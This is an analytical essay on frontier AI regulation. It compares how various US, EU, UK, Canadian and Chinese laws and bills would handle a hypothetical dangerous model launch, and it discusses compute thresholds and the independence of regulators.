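In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI tried to measure how often European rules keep models out of the region. They collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 and compared when each model became available in the United States, the EU and Britain. They then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

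Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in Britain (about 26). Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its models in the EU and 15% in Britain. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation, though the 68 seems to count the two markets separately. They attributed nine others to causes such as a shortage of computing power or a lack of support for local languages.

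These figures give Reynolds some support. Developers do hold products back because of regulation, and Smith cites the same study as evidence that legal friction is already slowing British access. But Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on a widely used index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though programmers there could use the model through its programming interface as soon as Americans could. The study found no public release that a company had delayed or withheld in Britain or the EU in the first five months of 2026.

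Most of the regulatory delays came from data protection law, especially doubts about whether a company could lawfully train a model on personal data. Tools that handled images, sound or live video ran into more trouble than text tools. These problems have little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed anything, a result reflected in the title of Figueiredo (2026), *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

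The gap between the two markets is the most useful result for anyone drafting a British law. Britain kept most of the EU's data protection rules after Brexit, so companies faced broadly similar legal texts in both places. The researchers think the EU had more delays because its authorities enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. If that is right, a testing law with clear duties and a short deadline might reduce Britain's access to models only slightly, while a vague one could do real harm even if officials never used it. The October clause would then be a greater risk than one would expect from its modest powers, at least until ministers publish the regulations.

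The study cannot settle the argument. It counts a minor update and a flagship model as one release each, and it relies on public explanations from companies that may have had reasons to blame a law they disliked. It measures public releases, so it leaves out the early access that AISI's officials fear losing. No British rule in those eight years required a safety test before release, so the study includes no example of the kind of law that Reynolds opposes.

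They also suggest that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation. They point to the export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, which Britain could not have prevented by regulating less.

Better evidence should come from the EU, where the Commission has been able to fine developers since August. If American companies keep launching their best models there on the same day as at home, Reynolds's warning will be harder to defend. Even then, a company might accept tests to keep 450 million potential customers but not for Britain's 70 million, unless the British tests added little to what the EU already requires.

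## One dangerous model under each design

The British proposals and their foreign counterparts are easier to compare on a single set of facts. Suppose a Californian company earned $6 billion in its last financial year and spent $12 billion on AI over the last three. It has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, using computing that cost $300 million, and plans to launch it in 30 days through an app and an API. On day 0 an outside evaluator finishes its assessment and concludes that the model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, giving help that no public source provides. The company disagrees, saying that the test was unrealistic and that its safeguards will block such requests, and it keeps to its launch date. Nobody knows of anyone planning an attack.

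In this hypothetical, every text has become law as written, officials have made any rules it needs, and the company sells in every country concerned. The evaluator is a licensed assessor under the FRONTIER Act and a registered one under Anthropic's draft. The table gives each text's actual status in early December 2026 and the largest penalty the company would risk before anyone was harmed.

| Design and status | Would officials learn of the danger before day 30? | Who could stop the launch? | What must be shown? | Earliest day an order binds | How long it lasts | Largest penalty |
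|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, AIDA (lapsed) | Only if someone told them | The minister | Reasonable grounds to believe in a risk of imminent, serious harm | Probably day 30 | No limit in the 2022 text | $180 million, if defiance counts as obstruction |
| EU AI Act (in force) | They would know of the model, but perhaps not the finding | The Commission | An apparent breach and an urgent danger, for an interim measure | Probably day 30 | No maximum for a restriction | $180 million |
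| China, Interim Measures (in force) | They would know of the service, but probably not the finding | The internet regulator | Nothing; the company must pass | Day 0, if the filing is still open | Until officials accept the filing | Suspension; fines only under other laws |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Only if an employee told them | A judge, if the Attorney General sues | An unreasonable risk of mass casualties | Within days of a lawsuit | Until the court lifts it | $30 million |
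| California, SB 53 (in force) | Perhaps, from a routine summary | Nobody | – | – | – | $1 million, for breaking its own framework |
| US, S. 5616 (lapsed) | Yes, from the company's test results | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Insufficiently mitigated risks to national security | When the review ends, up to 90 days after officials accept the notice | No end date | $1 million a day; ten years in prison |
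| US, S. 2938 (in committee) | Probably, from government tests | Nobody | – | – | – | At least $1 million a day, for refusing the tests |
| US, S. 5061 (in committee) | Probably, from tests starting by day 9 | Nobody | – | – | – | At least $100,000 a day, for withholding the model |
| US, FRONTIER Act (in committee) | Yes, by day 3 if the evaluator thinks the risk imminent | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk, on adequate evidence | Day 0 | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | $10 million a day; ten years in prison |
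| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Yes, by day 3 if the evaluator thinks the risk imminent | A judge, if the Commerce Department applies | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties | Day 0, by temporary order | Until the court lifts it | Contempt of court |
| UK, October clause (before Parliament) | Only if they inspected | Nobody | – | – | – | $240 million for refusing inspection, if ministers adopt the bill's own scale |

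### Who knows and who can act

S. 5616, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, none of which is law, would both alert an official to the danger and let someone stop the launch. Under S. 2938 and S. 5061, the government would probably learn of the danger but be able only to warn of it. Under Canada's bill, the EU Act and SB 1047, those with the power to act might learn of the finding only on the same day as the public.

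China's system would probably delay this launch without anyone noticing the pathogen. Beijing's filings take two months on average, so a company that didn't apply well before day 0 would miss its launch date. Once the model passed the content tests, it could go on sale with the dangerous ability intact.

Only the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft oblige the evaluator to tell the government. Under the other designs, an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement might say nothing. A sentence or two added to the EU Act could create the same duty and give the Commission most of the 30 days to prepare. But a developer who knows that every bad result goes to the authorities may hire fewer evaluators or ask them narrower questions, unless the law also makes the evaluation compulsory.

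The FRONTIER Act's three-day deadline is less strict than it looks, because it starts only once the evaluator has judged the risk imminent. An evaluator that doubts the risk is imminent, but no longer stands by an earlier favourable report, has seven days to send a supplement. The House bill requires the supplement to address whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe. The supplement would still arrive more than three weeks before the launch.

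The company's disagreement matters far more under some designs than others. A signed report from a qualified evaluator would probably give Canada's minister reasonable grounds to believe the harm would be serious, and the Commerce Secretary would need little more than that. A judge applying Anthropic's draft would also hear the company's experts and decide without deferring to anyone, so a single contested test might not be enough.

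The company's best argument, though, is that nothing is imminent, since there is no known attacker. Canada's bill, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all require some kind of imminence, but S. 5616 and SB 1047 do not. The tests in those two bills depend on how large the risk is and what the company has done about it, both of which the evaluator tried to assess.

A waiting period can delay a release even where nobody has the power to refuse it. To launch on day 30 under S. 5061, the company must give the National Security Agency the model by day 9. Senator Warner's later bill, with its 45-day wait, would have required access 15 days before the evaluator finished. A company that missed that date would have to postpone the launch.

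Under the FRONTIER Act, the company can shorten the provisional order by requesting a hearing quickly. If the Secretary serves the order on day 3, it can run until day 48, but it also lapses seven days after the Secretary decides on the request. A company that makes its request on day 3 should have a decision by day 33, and the order would lapse by day 40 unless a final order had replaced it.

### Forty-five days of defiance

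Suppose the company breaks the law for 45 days and pays the statutory penalty. At $6 billion a year, its revenue from all its products over that period is about $740 million.

| Penalty | Total after 45 days | Share of revenue in those 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 a day (S. 5061) | $4.5 million | 0.6% |
| $1 million a day (S. 5616 and S. 2938) | $45 million | 6% |
| 3% of annual turnover (EU AI Act) | $180 million | 24% |
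| $10 million a day (FRONTIER Act) | $450 million | 61% |

The last column shows roughly what share of the developer's revenue the new model would have to bring in for defiance to be profitable, ignoring the cost of running the model. A flagship model could easily bring in more than 6%, and it might well bring in more than 24%, especially if customers would otherwise leave for a rival.

A daily fine of $10 million overtakes the EU's single fine after 18 days, one of $1 million after 180 days, and one of $100,000 after nearly five years. The EU's 3% exceeds the FRONTIER Act's $450 million only for companies with annual turnover above $15 billion. Fixed sums also become outdated quickly in this industry. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.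 That is more than $100 million a day, over ten times the highest daily fine in any of these bills.

The figures are not strictly comparable, because S. 2938 and S. 5061 set minimum fines, while the FRONTIER Act, S. 5616 and the EU Act set maximums. The fines also punish different acts. The $100,000 fine is for withholding the model from the testers, and the $10 million fine is for disobeying an order to stop.

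The EU's fine would also arrive late, because the Commission could hardly build its case and hear the company within the 45 days.

Executives would probably obey because of the personal penalties rather than the cost to their company. A chief executive may be willing to spend $450 million of shareholders' money but not to risk the FRONTIER Act's prison term for wilful defiance, or its personal fine of up to $1 million per violation.

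### If the company publishes the weights

An order against an open-weight release must be binding by day 29. An order under S. 5616, the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft could meet that deadline, as could one under SB 1047 if an employee warned the Attorney General in time. Canada's minister and the European Commission would probably act only after the weights were public. China's rules would delay the company's chatbot but do not expressly forbid the company from posting the weights.

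Publishing a model's weights also makes daily fines less effective. A company that posted the weights in breach of a FRONTIER Act order and took them down that evening could argue that its violation lasted one day, for which the maximum fine is $10 million. The government would answer that the violation continues while copies circulate, but the company no longer controls those copies. A fine of 3% of turnover can reach $180 million however long the breach lasts, so it is a better deterrent against a release that nobody can undo.

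The company might also launch the closed model on day 30, receive no complaints, and publish the weights six months later. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing the weights as a "substantial modification", so the company would have to publish a new report on the model's risks. But it could post the report and the weights at the same time. Restarting the waiting period before any release of weights would close this gap and place little burden on developers who never publish them.

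### If the model stays inside the company

Suppose the company cancels the launch and gives the model only to its own researchers. The Commerce Secretary could still suspend it under the FRONTIER Act, and SB 1047 would have banned most such use. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model's release or use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). "Use" may include use by the developer. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could inspect the model but could not stop anyone from using it.

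The other designs offer much less. S. 5616, S. 5061 and China's filing rules would not apply, and lawyers dispute whether the EU Act would. Canada's minister could have ordered a company to stop "using" a system, but the government did not intend the bill's duties to cover research and development. The British clause might apply if an essential service depended on the company's other products, but not otherwise.

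The gap matters less than it seems for this danger, because a company knows who its employees are and can record what they ask the model. The remaining worries are a malicious insider and a thief who takes the weights. The gap is much more serious for a model that can act by itself or speed up AI research, because the harm can begin before anyone outside the company has access. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A company could start that process using only models it never sells.

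### If the developer is abroad

The company is Californian, so it is already foreign to Canada, the EU and Britain. It still has reasons to obey them, because it has customers there and probably offices and bank accounts too. The harder case is a developer with no staff or assets in the country and no plans to acquire any.

Several of the laws would still formally apply. The FRONTIER Act covers any frontier developer operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", and Smith says the British clause covers AI companies anywhere in the world. But a fine of $10 million a day would do little to deter a company that will never pay it. Regulators would probably lose the early warning too, because a developer that ignores American law will not hire an American-licensed evaluator.

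Officials would have to work through people within their own borders. China can have the foreign AI service blocked. A FRONTIER Act order binds anyone who knows of it and acts "in concert" with the developer, so the Commerce Department could send a copy to an American cloud company that hosts the model and ask a court to enforce the order. Britain's August amendment would let a minister tell hospitals and power stations to stop using the product. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are weaker here, because Article 93 is directed at the developer and Article 101 allows fines only against the developer.

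If the foreign company also publishes the weights, even the order to the cloud company may fail, because a business that downloads them and runs a copy for its own customers is arguably not acting in concert with the developer. The British order to users would still work.

### If training used 8 × 10²⁵ operations

If the training run had used only 8 × 10²⁵ operations and everything else were unchanged, including the evaluator's finding, SB 1047, SB 53, S. 5616, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act would not cover the model, because they all use a threshold of 10²⁶. The EU Act still would, since it presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. China's filing rules, Canada's bill, S. 5061 and the British clause could also cover it, because they do not depend on the number of operations.

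The smaller run uses about 27% as much computing as the original. If better algorithms let it produce a model with the same abilities, that model is as dangerous as before, but five of the American texts no longer apply to it. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would not apply either, because it covers only frontier models. The president could then restrict the model under another statute, and the company would not get the Act's hearings or time limits.

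This problem has already arisen. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward. The FRONTIER Act also counts this later training, so a run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations followed by 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10²⁶ and fall within the Act. Most of the year's Claude models were below the threshold even on this count.

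The threshold could still be useful despite the disclosure. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more compute. A law that starts at 10²⁶ could therefore cover a company's largest model but miss one that used less compute and is nearly as capable.

McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing Anthropic used, according to ifeng's *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). Laboratories usually keep their computing figures secret from competitors. A regulator with no power to demand them would have to rely on the company's own claim that its model was exempt.

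McCandlish also said that the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵ since June, though McCandlish expects the change to affect his company more than most. Its June framework would also limit coverage to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development, according to The Next Web. The company in this example would easily qualify.

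Lowering the threshold is a sensible fix, but the new one will become outdated as the old one did. The FRONTIER Act is badly designed for this because officials could only raise its threshold, even though the bill requires them to consider more efficient algorithms when they review it.

The alternative is to define covered models by what they can do. An agency lists the dangerous tasks, devises a test for each and sets the score at which the law applies. For biological weapons, the test could measure how much the model helps an amateur, as S. 5616 proposed. S. 5061 defines covered models by capability and includes those that someone could modify to perform well at dangerous tasks, so the company's argument about its safeguards would fail if further training could remove them.

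The weakness is that the company's disagreement becomes a dispute about whether the law applies at all. A company that believes its model scores below the threshold will also believe it need not submit the model for testing, and the government cannot prove it wrong without a test.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, is somewhere between the two. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree to limits based partly on this measure. Loss falls when algorithms improve as well as when computing grows, so a limit on loss would catch an efficient model that a count of operations misses. Pachocki proposed it for developers to pace themselves voluntarily, but a legislature could use the same measure.

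Pre-training loss would make a poor legal trigger by itself. Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Developers could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. A general score also does not show whether a model knows how to make a pathogen.

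Legislators can avoid much of the difficulty by using different triggers for different powers. Companies above a low threshold of computing or spending could be required to disclose their figures and submit their models for testing. The power to stop a release could then depend on the test results. The company with the smaller model would have to submit it for testing, however confident it was, and the argument on day 0 would be about the results. A small company that trained a dangerous model below both thresholds would still not be covered, unless officials could designate individual models, as the European Commission can.

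## Independence and political control compared

Anyone trying to stop the Californian company's model would have had to act on disputed evidence against a business with billions of dollars at stake. Under most of the designs, the decision would fall to a minister or to an official whom a minister could overrule. Other industries have tried both political control and independence, and the records of nuclear and competition regulators give some idea of how each works.

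### Seven protections against interference

*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) distinguishes a regulator's formal independence, which is visible in the statute that creates it, from its de facto independence, which is how freely it acts from day to day. The paper's checklist covers the position of the agency's head, the agency's relations with elected politicians, its money and staff, and its powers.

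Seven protections from such a checklist matter most for a regulator that might have to stop a frontier model:

- no single minister or president chooses its head
- the head serves a fixed term
- politicians can dismiss the head only for a reason such as misconduct
- ministers do not control its budget
- no minister can give it instructions or overturn its decisions
- the regulator or a judge signs an order to stop a model, not a minister
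- an independent court can hear a challenge

The table gives one point for each protection. It scores the office that would do most of the enforcement work.

| Design | Office scored | Protections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, AIDA as amended in 2023 | AI and Data Commissioner | Court review | 1 |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Court review | 1 |
| China, Interim Measures | Cyberspace Administration of China | None | 0 |
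| California, SB 1047 | Attorney General | All except control of its budget | 6 |
| US, S. 5616 | Under Secretary of Commerce | Senate consent to the appointment, signature of orders, probable court review | 3 |
| US, FRONTIER Act (July text) | Under Secretary for AI Security | Court review of final orders | 1 |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | A judge's signature, appeal to a higher court | 2 |

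Britain's October clause would give its powers to ministers directly, so there is no regulator to score.

The score can depend on which body one counts as the regulator. The EU's AI Office scores one point because it is part of the Commission, but the Commission itself would get six if judged on its independence from national governments. California's Attorney General scores well because the governor does not choose or dismiss the Attorney General. But the Attorney General still has to raise money and win elections in the state where many of the developers are based.

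No design gives its regulator a secure budget, and the FRONTIER Act is especially weak here. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the July bill establishes the position of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorises no money for the office, gives it no special hiring powers and lets it charge very few fees. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Commerce Department's existing testing centre and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale. An office without its own experts would have to rely on what developers and their assessors told it, even if its head's job were secure.

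*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) weights each legal protection by how well it separates agencies with strong legal independence from those with weak independence, which is less crude than counting every protection equally. Rules on whether the head may hold another public office had a weight of 1.52, while the source of the agency's funding had a weight of only 0.13. Hanretty and Koop dropped the method of appointing the head because it did not fit the pattern. These weights describe which provisions tend to occur together in statutes, so they don't prove that funding is unimportant in practice. They do suggest that drafters should consider the head's next job as well as the current one. An official who hopes for a second term, or for a post elsewhere in government, has a reason to please the minister, and a single non-renewable term removes only the first of these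 incentives.

### The case for independence

In the 1990s, the Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone made the best-known modern argument for independent regulators. He argued that politicians can't make credible long-term promises because they will be tempted to break them later.

Suppose a minister announces that no company may release a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Blocking such a model would immediately lose investment, annoy customers and start a quarrel with a large company. It might prevent a disaster, but nobody would ever know whether it had. The minister is therefore tempted to make an exception. Developers expect this, so they spend less on safeguards than if they believed the announcement. A regulator whose career does not depend on the next election or the investment figures has less reason to give way, so companies are more likely to prepare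 for a refusal.

*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) adds a second motive for delegating. A government that fears losing power may hand decisions to an agency so that its successors cannot easily reverse its policy. This matters for AI because frontier developers plan data centres and research over several years, while ministers can change at any time. AEI's *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation* argues more generally that companies and consumers need predictable rules.

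Gilardi and Maggetti report that regulators of energy, telecoms and finance have the most formal independence, while those for food safety and the environment have less. The usual explanation is that governments granted this independence to persuade private investors to put money into newly opened markets. AI safety regulation is closer to food safety regulation, since its main purpose is to protect the public, not to reassure investors. The low scores in the table fit that history. But Majone's argument applies at least as strongly to AI, because governments are more tempted to make exceptions for more valuable products.

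Independence from ministers is also different from independence from industry. Hanretty and Koop discuss Maggetti's suggestion that a regulator more independent of politicians may rely more on the companies it oversees. The danger is obvious in AI, where many of the people best able to test a frontier model have worked for a developer and may want to do so again. A statute that protects the regulator from ministers therefore also needs rules on shareholdings and later employment in the industry.

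### The case for political control

Banning the release of an important technology is a political choice as well as a technical one, and Britain's business committee wanted a government accountable to Parliament to make such choices. The US Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) made the same argument in constitutional terms, reasoning that if an elected president controls the officials who carry out the law, voters know whom to blame and remove when those officials use their power badly.

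Elections are a poor way to supervise a single decision because voters judge a government on its whole record every few years. They are unlikely to punish it for a catastrophe that has not happened yet, and removing the minister after one does not help the victims. An American president in a second term also cannot stand for re-election.

Supporters of political control also argue that ministers have access to secret intelligence. A spy agency might learn, for example, that a terrorist group is waiting for a particular model. That is a good reason to include officials with security clearances in the decision, but not necessarily to let a minister make it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses classified information when it decides what kind of attack a power station must withstand.

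Another argument against independence is that it protects bad regulators as well as good ones. In his concurring opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Gorsuch tells the story of William Humphrey, whose dismissal led the Court in 1935 to uphold the independence of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Humphrey was a former congressman who owed his seat mainly to party loyalty. The law protected him as if he were a neutral expert, although he had close ties to timber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. A frontier AI regulator could have the same problem if a president friendly to one developer appointed its head for a seven-year term.

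### Nuclear regulators in Japan and the United States

Until 2012, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulating and promoting nuclear power as part of ordinary civil service careers. In 2007, reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency nevertheless judged that NISA was effectively independent, and suggested that Japanese law could make this clearer.

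In July 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the March 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power. The nuclear regulator, NISA, and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, but NISA had not made the company fix the problem.

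Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority took over nuclear safety regulation in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of parliament, and can dismiss them only on limited grounds. The authority is attached to the environment ministry, but the minister does not direct its safety decisions. The law that created the authority also restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

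The authority has since shown that it can refuse an application. In November 2024 it rejected a request to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first formal refusal under the post-Fukushima standards, and the government wanted more reactors running at the time. But politicians kept some influence over the authority. In 2014 they replaced Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist known for his strict reviews of faults, when his term ended, and one of the new commissioners had received money from nuclear companies. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from the safety law to a law that the industry ministry administers.

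Japan's experience is stronger evidence for separating regulation from promotion than for excluding politicians altogether. It counts against housing an AI regulator in Canada's industry ministry or the US Commerce Department, both of which exist partly to help the companies concerned. But it is a single case, and people remember it because it ended in disaster. Other regulators have been part of ministries that promote the industry they regulate without a catastrophe, and their record is harder to study because nobody held an inquiry.

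Under a 1954 law, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed reactors. Public hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973 revealed that some of the commission's own experts had doubts about safety that its leaders had played down. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission, gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and gave research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

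Many of the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing staff moved to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, even though a new statute had changed the agency's mission. An AI regulator that took most of its staff from a promotional ministry, or from the developers, could face the same difficulty.

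Later critics have accused the NRC of the opposite fault, too much caution. An agency that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap, clean electricity has a reason to ask for more studies. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The same incentive could make an independent AI regulator too cautious, particularly if it had to approve models before release.

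### Replacing the chair of Britain's competition authority

In January 2025 the British government replaced Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), more than two years before his term was due to end. The CMA can block mergers and fine companies, and its inquiry groups decide cases without instructions from ministers. The law allows a minister to dismiss its chair only for reasons such as incapacity or misbehaviour. Bokkerink resigned after ministers made it known that they wanted the CMA to do more for economic growth, so they did not have to dismiss him.

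Jonathan Reynolds, who was also business secretary at the time, chose Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. The CMA had just gained new powers over large technology companies and was investigating the cloud computing market, where Amazon is a leading supplier. Gurr had left Amazon in 2020 and the CMA has rules on conflicts of interest, but his appointment made the government's message to the regulator unusually forceful.

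What ministers did can reasonably be defended. They had campaigned on economic growth, they gave the CMA general priorities instead of orders about particular mergers, and its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, stayed. A democratic government should have some say over how a regulator balances competing aims. But their actions also made the CMA's later decisions harder to trust. In March 2025, after more than a year, the CMA concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. Its legal reasons show no sign of political influence, but anyone who suspected such influence now had a reason to ask about it.

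An AI regulator would be at least as exposed to political pressure. A minister who disliked its caution could ask the chair to leave in the week before a model's release, and a chair with little public support might resign without resisting. The statute could not oblige a chair to stay, but it could make this harder by requiring any early departure, or request for one, to go before a parliamentary committee within days.

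### Whether legal independence works in practice

The CMA's experience is common in Europe. Hanretty and Koop found that ministers dismiss few heads of agencies, because most leave before a minister can force them out. More often, governments decline to reappoint them. British ministers did this in about 2000 to the head of the Office of Fair Trading, the CMA's predecessor. Some observers said at the time that he had refused politically inspired requests for investigations. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) also describes European politicians who created powerful independent regulators and then politicised them.

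Cases like these show that governments can get round legal protections, but not how much those protections help on average. Hanretty and Koop tried to measure that. Because nobody can observe every private threat or favour, they used the dates of service of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 West European countries, covering fields from competition to food safety. They combined two signs of political interference: how often an agency changed its chief executive, and how often a change of government led to a new one within six months.

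Agencies with more formal independence were also more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence (a typical difference between agencies) raised actual independence by around 0.2 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. The strength of a country's rule of law mattered more than twice as much. Agencies were also more independent where a government needed the agreement of more parties or institutions before it could act, since this makes it harder to punish a regulator.

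Hanretty and Koop use Greece's financial markets regulator to show the limits of a good statute. For the regulator to be as free from politics as Germany's, Greece would have needed both Norway's level of respect for law and one of the strongest statutes in the sample.

The result is somewhat fragile. Before the researchers allowed for other differences between countries, formal and actual independence had almost no correlation (0.03). The effect also became less certain when they counted changes of chief executive within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six. Turnover is an imperfect sign of interference, since a chief executive who does what the government wants may keep the job for years. The method would have missed the CMA episode because the government replaced the chair but kept the chief executive, and because it acted slightly more than six months after taking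 office.

A smaller study, Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007), is less encouraging for drafters. It compared statutes with practice and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti plot the two measures for 16 regulators of finance, telecoms and competition. Formal independence explains only about 5% of the variation in actual independence, and the slight upward trend could easily be due to chance. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority had more independence in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had less.

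Maggetti's 16 cases could easily be too few to detect an effect as small as the one Hanretty and Koop found, so the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both imply that a legislature should not expect too much from a clause about dismissal. Maggetti found that older agencies tended to be freer from politicians, which would leave a new AI regulator least independent in its first years, but Hanretty and Koop found no significant effect of age in their larger sample.

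Neither study measures whether independent regulators make better decisions. Hanretty and Koop note that even the research on central banks, the most thoroughly studied case, is inconclusive about whether independence improves results. An AI regulator could be entirely independent of ministers and still misinterpret a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the limits on Congress

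Congress can no longer give most federal regulators the protection from dismissal that Japan gave its nuclear commissioners. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in his favor and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

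The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the president must be able to dismiss at will the officials who use that power on the president's behalf. The Court classed three FTC activities as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies itself, and suing in federal court. Any federal body that could stop an AI release would almost certainly do at least one of these. Even under Anthropic's draft, where a judge makes the final decision, the president would control the officials who decide whether to go to court.

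Similar protections at dozens of other commissions now look very weak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). These probably include the protections at the NRC, which Congress created in 1974 to separate nuclear safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. President Trump had already dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

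Justice Sotomayor, joined by two other justices, argued in dissent that the ruling upset more than a century of practice and would cause chaos in the lower courts. She also asked why agencies that influence monetary policy should be the only exception. The Court had set the Federal Reserve apart because of its distinct history, which goes back to the national banks of the early republic, and a new AI regulator could not claim a comparable one. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom the president had tried to dismiss. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow because it was based on the administration's failure to let her argue her case.

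The *Slaughter* ruling leaves Congress some room to protect officials from dismissal, particularly testers. The majority distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier case had treated as an aid to Congress's own work. A body that only tested models and reported the results might therefore keep its protection, but that protection would be in doubt if the body had to sue a developer to get access. Congress could avoid part of that problem by placing the testers in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. The Commerce Department would then enforce the duty to give access, so a president who wanted to keep the testers out could tell the department not to enforce it.

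The Court also did not decide whether Congress may protect "inferior officers", who work under the head of a department, from removal. Older decisions allowed limits on removing some inferior officers whom the department head had appointed and who had limited duties and no role in making policy. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would probably not qualify, because that official would write regulations, but a chief scientist who ran the tests and certified the results might. Protecting either official would be risky, because *Slaughter* has made the older decisions less secure.

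The Congressional Research Service lists other methods of securing independence that do not depend on protection from dismissal: Senate confirmation, quorums, and voting rules that require support from at least one member of the minority party. These would suit the AI Safety Board in Senator Warner's 45-day bill better than a single Commerce Secretary. They make a board harder to capture, but they also make it more likely that the board will be unable to act. After President Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lacked a quorum for most of the year. An AI board without a quorum could not use a power to stop releases, and if the law required the board to approve each release, no model could be released.

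Congress can also leave more of the decision to courts, whose judges the president cannot dismiss. This is the strongest independence available under federal law, so the court-order requirement in Anthropic's draft is more attractive than it was before June 2026. The requirement would work best if state attorneys general could also apply for an order, because the president controls the Commerce Department but not them.

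*Slaughter* does not bind the states when they design their own agencies. California's governor appoints the state's utility commissioners for six-year terms, and only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote. The state could give an AI commission the same protection. AB 1 would instead leave emergency orders to an office whose director the governor appoints. Canada, Britain and the EU have no equivalent of *Slaughter*, so their designs' low scores reflect political choices.

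### Sharing the decision

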